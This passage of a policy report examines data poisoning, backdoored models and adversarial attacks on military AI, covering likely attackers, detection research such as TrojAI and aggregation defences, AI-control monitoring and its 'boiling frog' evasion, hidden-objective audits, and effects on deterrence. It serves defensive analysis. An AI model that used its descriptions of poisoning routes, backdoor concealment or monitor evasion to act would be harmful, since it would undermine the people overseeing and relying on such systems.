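Insiders have done more damage to models than any of these outsiders. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous errors, from insiders recruited by a foreign service or a criminal group to plant subtle, lasting faults. The ByteDance intern belongs to the first group. A recruited insider would be much more dangerous to a defence ministry, and is less likely to appear in the news.

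### Armed groups

No well-documented case has come to light of an insurgent or terrorist group corrupting an army's model or data. Hershkovitz's table of actors has eight rows, from states to hobbyists, but none for such groups. Using AI is easier than corrupting an army's AI. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Iran has used commercial models to find and target US bases, and an armed group with access to similar models could try the same.

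An armed group could still manage the cheaper routes in the table. It can disguise its vehicles, build decoys, stage a convoy where drones will see it, and post false sightings in the local language, perhaps about a village that no newspaper covers. It may learn something about the enemy's AI by watching which of its own vehicles are attacked. But armies also have people looking for vehicles, so a group that escapes a strike often cannot tell whether it deceived the software, the operator or neither.

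### Activists who publish poisoned data

Some people poison public data openly, as a protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by filling their training data with bad material. Its supporters hope this will discourage companies from collecting creative work and building ever larger models. Some propose flooding the internet with misleading AI-generated text, and others discuss uploading deliberately corrupted files.

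Many artists have the narrower aim of protecting their own pictures. They use a program called Nightshade to change an image slightly before posting it online. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but an image generator that trains on enough of these files can learn to associate the wrong content with a particular prompt. Hershkovitz calls this a defensive use of poisoning, since it harms only a developer who takes the artist's work.

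The movement has published poisoned data, but it is much less clear whether it has noticeably damaged a leading commercial model. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes such a model considerably harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph. Activists also announce their efforts, so developers can collect examples and train software to recognize them.

The danger to armed forces is mostly indirect. An altered painting won't make an image-recognition system miss a tank. TechRadar is more concerned about the specialized systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, because they often learn from smaller datasets and go through fewer security checks. A military contractor that collects public pictures or text without a large company's filters could have the same problem. Widespread activist poisoning would also make it easier for a state to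 hide its own, because an investigator who found corrupted files in a public collection would have to work out whether an intelligence service or an activist had put them there.

### What a well-resourced group could reach

A private group with a few million dollars and several good engineers, but no spies or satellites, could buy expired domains, post comments on 190,000 web pages and upload altered models under a convincing name. It could first test each method on openly available models. Its most likely target would be a commercial assistant that a military headquarters uses for summaries, because the group could check the effect on the public version of the same model. Even then, it would not know whether the headquarters had changed the model or which documents the assistant retrieved.

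The essay in The Forge predicts that commercial toolkits will let anyone neutralize a military that depends on AI. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans can calculate how to deceive a model, but only one that the user already has or can query. A group could get a copy of an enemy's model by capturing a drone that carries it, but the next software update might make that copy out of date.

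With enough money, the group might bribe a labeller or a supplier's employee, which would bring it much closer to a closed targeting system. It would first have to find out which company does the work and who there has access to the data, which intelligence services spend years learning. Afterwards, the group would probably have to rely on the employee's account of what happened, while intelligence services can often check by intercepting the enemy's messages.

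### What secrecy hides

No state has publicly admitted corrupting another's military AI, and there is no well-documented public case of one doing so. Such attacks could happen without becoming public. The attacker has reason to keep quiet so that it can use the method again. The victim may mistake the failure for an ordinary error, and a victim that discovers the tampering has good reason to classify it, since announcing it would tell the attacker that the method worked. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief says the contest takes place largely out of public view, in research laboratories, classified facilities and companies.

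Secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate. ExecutiveGov states that adversaries are looking for ways to compromise US defence AI. This is probably true, but the incidents it describes are laboratory experiments and an influence campaign involving commercial chatbots, and the same article advertises a conference panel on the subject. The larger amount of Chinese writing also doesn't prove that China is more active than the United States. PLA Daily is a public newspaper that foreign analysts read for clues, whereas an American plan to poison a foreign model would almost certainly be secret.

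How much the silence means depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that some state has corrupted another's military AI. If the public would learn of such an attack only 10 percent of the time, the absence of any known case lowers the probability from 50 percent to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47 percent

If the public would learn of it 90 percent of the time, the same absence lowers the probability to

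0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9 percent

Disguised vehicles are closer to the second case, because commercial satellites and drone cameras photograph them within days, even if nobody can prove why a crew painted them. A backdoor in a targeting model is closer to the first. Even if we knew that no such backdoor had ever worked, we could not tell whether states had chosen not to plant one, lacked the ability, or had tried and failed.

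## How defenders detect, limit and recover from tampering

A defence ministry may never learn whether anyone has tampered with its models, so it has to protect them without waiting for proof. Most research has concentrated on the finished model. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a working group of US defence and intelligence organizations, criticizes this focus and calls for protection at every stage, starting with data collection.

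### Records, signatures and labels

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who changed it. For a picture in the vehicle collection, the record would list the sensor, the time, the labeller and every later edit. Shipp and colleagues say it is critical to consider this chain of custody for labels as well as pictures.

Cryptographic signing makes such a record hard to forge. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one pixel does. The camera or its operator signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed this exact file. The check exposes a picture swapped through an expired web domain, a label altered in storage, or a model replaced on its way to the buyer.

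A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that its content is true. If an enemy disguises its tanks with red stars, a camera that works correctly will still sign the photograph. A disloyal labeller can sign a false label with a genuine key, though if the label is found to be false, investigators will know whose other labels to check. If a ministry signs an old archive, its signature will also cover any data that was poisoned before then.

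Labels need checks by people. In the invented example of the vehicle recognizer, a labeller slipped 200 falsely labelled tanks into 100,000 pictures. If a supervisor rechecks 1,000 pictures at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 200 is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

But if honest labellers get 1 percent of pictures wrong, the same check will also find about ten innocent mistakes. The supervisor would see a dozen errors, two of them planted, and would have to notice that those two tanks carry the same chequered panel. A stronger measure is for three people to label each picture independently, with the majority's answer accepted. One disloyal labeller then can't change a label that both colleagues get right, but the work costs three times as much. Neither measure helps against the red stars, because those labels are correct.

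### Whether filters beat chance

Developers can also use software to look for poisoned examples before the final training run. Hershkovitz writes that studies "repeatedly show" that the best detectors do only marginally better than chance at realistic levels of poisoning. His footnote cites one study, Improta (2025), *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, which did not test images or ordinary text.

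Improta used three small models that turn a description of a task into Python code. She replaced safe code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the descriptions alone, so the poison had no trigger. Between 5 and 20 percent of the 1,200 examples were poisoned. She then tried three kinds of detector:

- Spectral signatures look at how the trained model represents each example internally and flag the examples that lie farthest out along the main directions of variation.
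- Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups by the model's internal activity, on the assumption that one group will hold the poison.
- Static analysis searches the code itself for known insecure patterns and needs no trained model.

Her main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags):

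F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Improta does not compare her results with chance. A detector that cannot tell poisoned examples from clean ones can still reach 100 percent recall by flagging every example, and its precision will then equal the share of examples that are poisoned.

| Poisoned share | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1, spectral signatures | F1, static analysis |
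|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

Hershkovitz's claim is about right for spectral signatures. On one of the three models at 20 percent poisoning, only 3 percent of the examples this method flagged were poisoned, far worse than picking at random. Activation clustering reached 0.40 at best. The claim is wrong for static analysis, which at 5 percent poisoning found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and raised 80 false alarms. About 30 percent of the examples it flagged were therefore poisoned, six times the share in the data.

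Hershkovitz also cites Improta's study as evidence about poisoning rates below 1 percent, but the study did not test rates that low. Improta warns that the results may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of poisoning. Static analysis worked because programmers have spent decades listing insecure patterns in code, and no such list exists for images of tanks.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion by showing it altered pictures with the correct labels. For each training picture, the program first looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture:

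choose θ to minimize the average, over the training pictures, of the largest L(f(x + δ; θ), y) with no pixel changed by more than ε

In the linear recognizer with 10,000 pixels, an attacker could lower the score by ε times the combined size of all the weights, or 2.0. Adversarial training pushes the model to rely on a few strong clues instead of thousands of faint ones, because the attacker adds up the faint ones. But the faint clues also carry real information, so a model that ignores them makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

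Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at MIT published the standard version of adversarial training in 2017 and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their ordinary network classified 95.2 percent of clean pictures correctly and 3.5 percent of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3 percent and raised the second to 45.8 percent, so the model still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. Training also took roughly eight times as much computing, because finding the most damaging change to each picture required seven extra passes through the network at each training step.

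Adversarial training protects against the kind of change the developers trained on. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a large sticker or zebra stripes. Retraining on examples of a known disguise often takes fewer resources and works better. RAND, for example, almost completely restored its detector's performance by retraining it on pictures of vehicles with radar reflectors. Adversarial training also doesn't reliably remove backdoors, and in *Sleeper Agents* it sometimes taught models to hide them.

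### A thousand models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) is a defence against poisoning that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a hash of each training example to assign the example to one of k separate portions. The developer trains one model on each portion, and the models vote on every new picture. An example's portion depends only on the example itself, so adding a new one never moves the others.

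Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture. 640 answer "tank", 300 answer "truck" and 60 give some other answer. An inserted example reaches only one model. At worst it moves that model's vote from "tank" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two. After r insertions, "tank" is still ahead as long as

640 − r > 300 + r, or r < 170

With 169 inserted examples, the worst possible result is 471 to 469. With 170, it is a tie, which could go to "truck" under the tie-breaking rule. Up to 169 insertions therefore cannot change the answer, however the attacker designs them and whichever models they reach. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different portion, so the guarantee covers up to 84 altered examples.

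The owner does not need clean data to use this result, because the argument also applies to removing examples. If up to 169 of the examples behind a 640 to 300 vote were planted, removing them would not change the answer.

But the guarantee also protects the original answer if it was wrong. The number of insertions it withstands varies from picture to picture, and a vote of 510 to 480 withstands only 14. For a backdoor, the guarantee depends on the vote on the picture containing the trigger, so a chequered panel that confuses clean models gets past the defence. The labeller's 200 pictures would exceed the limit of 169, but the attack would succeed only if at least 170 of them each changed a different model's vote.

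The drawback of this protection is that the models learn from less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test pictures still have a guaranteed correct answer.

| Training pictures | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
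| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 1,000 | 45% | Not applicable |

When 1,000 models were trained on CIFAR-10, each learned from about 50 pictures and was right 23 percent of the time on its own. Fewer than half of the combined answers were correct, so the last column has no figure for this case. Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples, but tanks in woodland are probably closer in difficulty to the CIFAR-10 pictures, or harder.

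The defence loses much less accuracy if the developer trusts the pictures and doubts only the labels. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled collection, and only the labels have to be divided among them. In this version, 1,000 models scored 89 percent on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. This would suit a force that takes its own photographs and pays an outside firm to label them.

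Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how these defenses affect accuracy and computing time, using 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5 percent with one model to 35.9 percent with three and 18.3 percent with 16. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9 because they made each model smaller, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 119 seconds instead of 15. A data centre could handle the extra computation, but a small drone might not be able to.

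They also attacked the models with a simple backdoor, a black square. Splitting the data among 16 models can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned pictures, but it also helped against 32, when the attack worked 23 percent of the time on the group and 70 percent on a single model. With 384 poisoned pictures, splitting the data hardly helped, as the attack worked 97 percent of the time on the group and 98 percent on a single model.

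Later versions improve the guarantee modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the portions overlap, which raised the share of pictures with a guarantee by up to three to five percentage points without reducing accuracy. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting. None of these methods has become practical for large language models, since few organizations could afford to train even a dozen of them on separate data.

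### What TrojAI found

A buyer who receives only a finished model can't filter or divide up its training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI for such buyers from 2020. Its final report is Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. The evaluators trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors that had to distinguish the two kinds among models the teams had never seen. Detectors were scored by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

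The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the detector can learn from a library of similar clean and backdoored ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the attacker's goal. For each possible answer t, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer to many different pictures:

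choose Δ to minimize the average of L(f(x + Δ; θ), t) + λ × size of Δ

If a tiny patch makes a model label every image a truck, and every other label takes a large patch, "truck" is probably the target of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew, though it takes much more computing.

Trigger inversion also raised false alarms, because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model trained only on pictures of cows on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The report calls these flaws "natural trojans". An enemy could exploit one just as well as a planted backdoor, so a ministry would want to fix both. But it would waste months if it investigated every natural trojan as sabotage.

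The recovered triggers can be hard to interpret. One TrojAI team used image generators to turn them into recognizable pictures and entered a competition in which 100 people had to identify each trigger from eight options. A clownfish patch was correctly identified by 92 percent of them, but a wood-grain texture by only 5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

On language models, detection results depended on how strong the backdoor was. In a 2024 round, four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the score fell in the worst case to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weak backdoors lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to be conclusive. But Zhan and colleagues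 found that ordinary backdoors worked only 7 to 20 percent of the time after a buyer's own fine-tuning, so a ministry would do well to scan a base model when it arrives, before fine-tuning weakens the signs of a backdoor.

The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete, which seems inconsistent with four perfect scores. The teams probably scored so well because they faced fairly simple triggers and could practise on similar models. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters.

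Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI's methods could make triggers less effective while keeping most of a model's accuracy, but none let the owner be sure that the model was clean. A ministry that finds a backdoor in an important model should replace the model if it can.

### Detection in language models since TrojAI

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a different way to find backdoor triggers. Language models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, so the right prompt can make a backdoored model reproduce pieces of them, sometimes including the trigger. The paper's scanner collects these pieces and tests which ones change the model's internal activity and output as a trigger would. It needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that writes subtly different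 vulnerable code each time would be harder to catch.

Red-teamers also do much better with full access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Lamerton and Roger's audits of secretly loyal models also suggested that greater access helps. A ministry that buys access to a model through a vendor's website gives up most of these methods, so it has a strong reason to demand the weights and a record of the training data in the contract.

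Inspectors can sometimes watch for a trigger they already know. In the TrojAI language models, a probe that computed a weighted sum of the model's internal activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an average score of 0.935. The score was almost perfect when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Building the probe requires examples of the trigger, so it is more useful for guarding a model after the trigger has been found than for finding it.

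### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to defend against evasion attacks. It sought defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because researchers had repeatedly broken defences built for a single attack. Shipp and colleagues listed GARD in 2020 among the programmes leading the field.

GARD's most useful products were resources for testing. They include Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. DARPA also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In 2024, DARPA began handing GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Neither GARD nor anyone else has delivered the general guarantee of robustness that the programme was named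 for.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA announced in 2025, has the more practical aim of building a red team that can serve as a model for others. The team would attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles using physical objects, electronic warfare, hacking and adversarial machine learning together. This would fill the gap that RAND's field test exposed, since attacks that work on image files often fail outdoors. So far, DARPA has mostly made public only SABER's aims. Any success rates against vehicles close to fielding would probably be classified.

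### Watching a model in service

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that owners prepare for the possibility that they will never be sure a model is free of tampering. In the approach they call AI control, other software monitors the model in use and blocks harmful actions. A staff agent, for example, could be allowed to draft a supply order but not send it.

For a recognizer, a simple monitor is a second model trained on separate data. Suppose both are right on 96 percent of pictures, make errors independently and have only two answers to choose from. They will disagree on

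2 × 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 7.7 percent

of pictures. Analysts would look at 77 pictures in every 1,000, and a tank hidden by a backdoor in one model would usually be among them. If both models grew out of the same poisoned base model, they would agree and the tank would stay hidden.

Many monitoring programs learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. If they keep learning from live data, an attacker can shift the data a little at a time until hostile activity counts as normal. Shipp and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" attack. Comparing current data with a fixed baseline from months earlier would make the attack harder, though the baseline goes out of date as the war changes.

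A different kind of sensor can expose an error that all camera-based models share, and a report that arrived by a separate route can expose a forged document. These checks take time, so staffs will probably reserve them for the decisions that are hardest to undo.

### Falling back and rebuilding

A headquarters that suspects tampering has to keep working while specialists investigate. It can return to manual analysis only if enough people still know how to do it. The US corps that used Maven to do with 20 people what had once occupied 2,000 would be unable to replace the other 1,980 quickly. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would at least show which tasks to keep and which to drop.

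Recovery starts with preserving the suspect model, because it may be the only evidence of how the attack worked. The owner then restores an earlier version from a store that intruders cannot alter, and checks its hash. If investigators can identify the poisoned data, they remove it and retrain. They also have to trace other models built on the compromised one and assessments that relied on its answers. These steps require archived copies of the data, the training program and the random numbers used in training, which nobody can recreate afterwards.

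The hardest decision in recovery is how old a backup to restore. A backdoor may sit unused for years, and every backup from that period will contain it. If the owner cannot reliably date the tampering, it may have to start again from data that it can verify piece by piece.

Partitioned training makes this repair faster. Each example is used to train only one model, so removing 200 known bad examples means retraining at most 200 of 1,000 models. At the 0.3 minutes per model that Levine and Feizi report for CIFAR-10, this would take at most an hour on one processor, compared with five hours to retrain all 1,000. If somebody knows which documents in a retrieval system are false, the repair is even easier, because the owner can delete them and ask the question again.

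### Official guidance and legal duties

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance titled *AI Data Security*. It covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate. The agencies advise organizations to track provenance, check hashes, sign each revision of a dataset, limit access and encrypt stored data. These are sound ways to keep data unchanged.

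The US Congress has gone further for the military. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 ordered a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in large AI models the Pentagon is adopting. The act for fiscal year 2026 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, covering threats such as tampering with models. It also requires a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department, and this framework must address data poisoning, insiders and other supply-chain risks. The framework binds contractors as the Pentagon writes it into its procurement rules, so its effect depends on how specific those rules are. A requirement to hand over weights and signed training records would change much more than a general instruction to manage supply-chain risk.

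Elsewhere, most rules are voluntary or civilian. Britain published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Under China's standard for public generative AI services, developers should reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful, a threshold far too high to catch 250 poisoned documents among billions.

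Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for enough protection on their own. They want the US government to run red-team exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private firms try to poison leading models. They also propose a centre where developers and security agencies would share warnings. This would help if a ministry found a backdoor in a popular base model but didn't know which other users to warn.

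### Which routes stay open

| Route | Defence that helps most | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping or editing files in storage or transit | Hashes and signatures | Changes made before signing, or with a stolen key |
| False labels | Independent labellers; partitioned training on trusted pictures | Collusion, or more false labels than the vote can absorb |
| Staged scenes and poisoned public text with plausible content | Several sources; separate models that vote | True pictures of misleading scenes; large campaigns |
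| A backdoored model from a supplier | Trigger inversion with full access; a second model from another supplier | Weak or complex triggers; very large models; a shared base model |
| Disguises and calculated patterns | Other kinds of sensor; quick retraining | The first use of a new design |
| False reports and hidden instructions | Independent confirmation; limits on what an agent may do | A plausible report on a subject with no other source |

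The problem in the first row is the closest to being solved, with methods that ordinary cybersecurity has used for decades. A ministry has no good technical reason not to adopt them. False labels are also manageable if the ministry controls the pictures and can pay to have them labeled more than once.

Backdoored models are harder to detect than the TrojAI scores suggest. The undetectability proofs show that no scanner can work on every possible model, and a supplier that knows which scanner the buyer uses can test its backdoor against that scanner before delivery. The buyer's best protection may be to keep a second supplier whose model has a different origin. A second supplier is expensive, though, and few suppliers offer the largest language models.

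Defenses are weakest against an enemy who places something misleading where a sensor will accurately record it. Signatures, access controls and clean training code can all work as intended and still let an image of a decoy into the database. The US and allied guidance deals mainly with the custody of data, which begins only after the sensor has taken the picture.

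## Effects on trust, deterrence and escalation

A force that can't prove its models are free of tampering still has to decide how far to rely on them, while its rivals and allies make their own guesses about how reliable the models are. Those judgments can change what states do in a crisis even if no tampering has occurred.

### RAND Europe's five findings

On 29 September 2026 RAND Europe, the European arm of the RAND Corporation, published its study for the British Foreign Office on how attacks on AI affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. RAND Europe analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure, and drew five findings from them:

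- If British AI is vulnerable, or others merely believe it is, British defence looks less credible to adversaries and allies.
- Attacks on AI may tip the balance between offence and defence towards offence.
- Malfunctions are hard to tell from attacks and attackers are hard to identify, which leaves room for miscalculation and mistrust.
- Non-state groups are gaining the means to attack AI, which makes attribution harder still.
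- Where conventional and nuclear forces share command, control and communications, someone attacking the conventional side could hit the nuclear side by accident.

These are judgments about hypothetical events. The finding on non-state groups seems to depend least on proof of their skill, because a group can confuse an investigation just by falsely claiming credit for a malfunction.

RAND Europe wants governments to treat such attacks as a risk to strategic stability and not only as a technical problem. It recommends sturdier systems with fallback options, expertise beyond specialist technical teams, and discussion of the subject in international forums on AI. It also wants governments to review significant incidents, share information about threats with allies, develop clear red lines, prepare responses and set up channels for talking to rivals. Such channels are easy to set up, but a denial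 without evidence would do little to reassure a rival, because a guilty state would also deny responsibility.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Suppose a recognizer fails to report a column of tanks. Beforehand, the staff put the chance that someone had tampered with it at 2 percent. In this situation a tampered model would fail 60 percent of the time and a clean one 10 percent. Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be tampered and 12 of those would fail, while 98 of the 980 clean ones would fail too. The chance that this failure came from a tampered model is therefore

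12 ÷ (12 + 98) ≈ 11 percent

Tampering is now more than five times as likely as before, but eight times out of nine the model is clean.

Now suppose the same failure happens during a crisis, when the staff already put the chance of tampering at 20 percent:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60 percent

The staff would conclude that an attack was more likely than not, although they had learned nothing more about the model.

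Military staffs have some reason to start from a higher estimate of tampering in a crisis, since that is when an enemy would want to activate a dormant backdoor. But crises also expose models to unfamiliar places and newly camouflaged vehicles, so clean models fail more often too. If the clean failure rate rises to 30 percent, the chance of tampering is 33 percent instead of 60. A staff that adjusts only its suspicion of the enemy will mistake ordinary failures for attacks.

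Repeated failures can mislead in a similar way. Three independent failures would raise the chance of tampering from 2 percent to about 82 percent. But if snow caused all three, the staff would learn little more from them than from one.

Even 60 percent is only the chance that somebody tampered with the model. If the staff think there is an even chance that the culprit was someone other than the state they are confronting, such as an insider or a third country, the chance that this state did it is 30 percent. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's chief scientist, also warns that complex AI systems make foreign interference hard to distinguish from breakdowns. Peacetime testing would help, because a force that has measured how often its clean model fails in snow or against new camouflage does not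 have to guess that rate during a crisis.

### When suspicion does the damage

An enemy might benefit from fear of corrupted AI without corrupting any model. If commanders hear a rumour that one model contains a backdoor, they may switch off others that work properly. This helps the enemy only if the commanders believe the rumour and act on it, and if whatever replaces the AI is worse.

How much suspicion should make a commander give up a system depends on the alternative. Take the same recognizer, which misses 10 percent of tanks if clean and 60 percent if tampered, and suppose that analysts working without it miss 30 percent. If p is the chance of tampering and every miss costs the same, the two options are equal when

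0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.6 × p = 0.3, so p = 40 percent

A commander who stops using the recognizer at an 11 percent chance of tampering is making a mistake if a tampered model's misses do no more harm than ordinary ones. But they may do more, because an enemy who tampers with a model chooses which tanks it overlooks. If each such miss does four times as much harm, the break-even point falls to about 9 percent, and the commander is right to switch the recognizer off. An enemy can therefore do harm by exaggerating the consequences of tampering, even if tampering seems no more likely.

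A rumour of this sort is also hard to disprove, because no scanner can certify every model as clean. In a 2018 RAND paper, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn listed the perceived potential of AI, whether or not it exists, among the things that affect deterrence. Perceived weaknesses probably affect it too.

There is little public evidence, though, of commanders abandoning useful AI out of suspicion. The known cases mostly show people trusting it too much. More distrust would have helped the analyst whose chatbot misread a Chinese ship's cargo. Doubt about what AI can do would also reduce the danger in "minority report", one of Kunertova's scenarios, in which states overestimate AI so badly that they mistake routine exercises for cover for a pre-emptive strike at machine speed.

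Distrust is most useful when staff respond by checking a particular answer against a separate source, and most harmful when they discard a whole system. Kunertova recommends exercises with ambiguous data, degraded sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without slowing down too much. Such exercises would also let a force measure how much worse it performs without the AI, which the calculation above had to represent with an invented figure.

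### The disclosure problem

A state that has secretly planted a backdoor in a rival's targeting system might hope to use it as a deterrent. The rival must believe the threat, and the obvious way to convince it is to demonstrate the backdoor. But after a demonstration the rival can replace the model, and the backdoor loses much of its value. A nuclear power does not face this problem when it displays a missile, because the display does not help anyone disarm it.

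This reasoning is sound for one particular backdoor, but each step has exceptions. A rival may believe a state's claim without proof if that state has a reputation for skilled cyber operations. Repair may also be slow if the rival has to replace a large model. And the attacker could reveal a backdoor in an unimportant system and leave the rival to worry about the rest. The rival would have reason to doubt that threat, though, because it knows that a state with only one backdoor could hint at having twenty.

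Secret access also fails to deter in a more dangerous way, since it can leave a rival confident enough to start a war. The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* urges the United States to build up the means to counter rivals' command, sensing and targeting systems before any conflict, partly to deter war. This can work if a rival doubts that its systems would survive. A rival whose targeting AI has been secretly corrupted has no such doubts, so it may start a war expecting to hit its targets and discover the problem only once fighting begins. The backdoor might then help the state that planted it win, but an open threat could have prevented the war.

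The owner of a backdoor also faces pressure to use it early in a crisis, because the rival's next update could remove it.

Kunertova proposes that NATO use "deterrence by ambiguity" against attacks on its AI. NATO would display its resilience, hide the workings of sensitive AI so that attackers can't judge what an attack would achieve, and warn of serious consequences without saying exactly what would trigger them. She also wants the allies to agree among themselves on what would trigger a response. RAND Europe, by contrast, wants clear red lines. NATO could combine the two approaches by telling rivals that certain systems, such as nuclear warning, are off limits and keeping quiet about the others.

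A threat to punish an attacker depends on knowing who it was, and few governments would retaliate if they were only 30 percent sure who was responsible. Being able to operate without the AI is a more dependable deterrent, because it reduces what an attacker can gain even if the attacker is never identified.

### Is attack cheaper than defence?

The European Leadership Network argues that making an AI system more resilient often makes it perform worse, as adversarial training does. A defender has to accept the worse performance even when no one is attacking, and has to guard every route when an attacker needs only one. The network's comparison between the cost of attacking an AI system and the cost of building one is a weaker argument. It doesn't settle whether attackers have the advantage, because a defender has to protect the system, not rebuild it.

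An attacker's costs look higher once failures are included. If an attempt costs $500,000 and works 8 percent of the time, each success costs on average

$500,000 ÷ 0.08 = $6.25 million

RAND's 2022 feasibility study found practical obstacles even to evasion attacks. Kunertova adds that cyberattacks on AI require intelligence work beforehand to find the right datasets and processing centres, and that their effects are hard to assess in real time.

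Her study also concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that are new in kind compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as forces come to depend on it. This usefully counters the idea that AI makes old security methods irrelevant. It doesn't settle which side needs more resources, since a familiar weakness such as a stolen password can take very few to exploit. The conclusion is also debatable, because a model that has learned something false from genuine, correctly labelled pictures contains no altered code and may involve no intrusion, so it differs from ordinary hacking.

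The finding comes from published documents, interviews and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars. The workshop participants thought an adversary's most likely actions against military AI were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Of these, only spreading misinformation is clearly an integrity attack. The participants judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power to be the least vulnerable.

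Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He believes that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit, and that AI will reduce it. Attacks on military AI would then become easier to attempt too. But even with more expertise, attackers would still not know whether poisoned data had affected a closed model, and defenders can use the same AI to look for flaws.

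The balance therefore depends on the route of attack. Attackers have the advantage where they control what a sensor photographs or can post whatever they like, but much less of one against a closed system whose owner keeps signed records. The evidence supports RAND Europe's claim that such attacks "may" favour the offence, but not a much stronger one.

### How a corrupted system could widen a conflict

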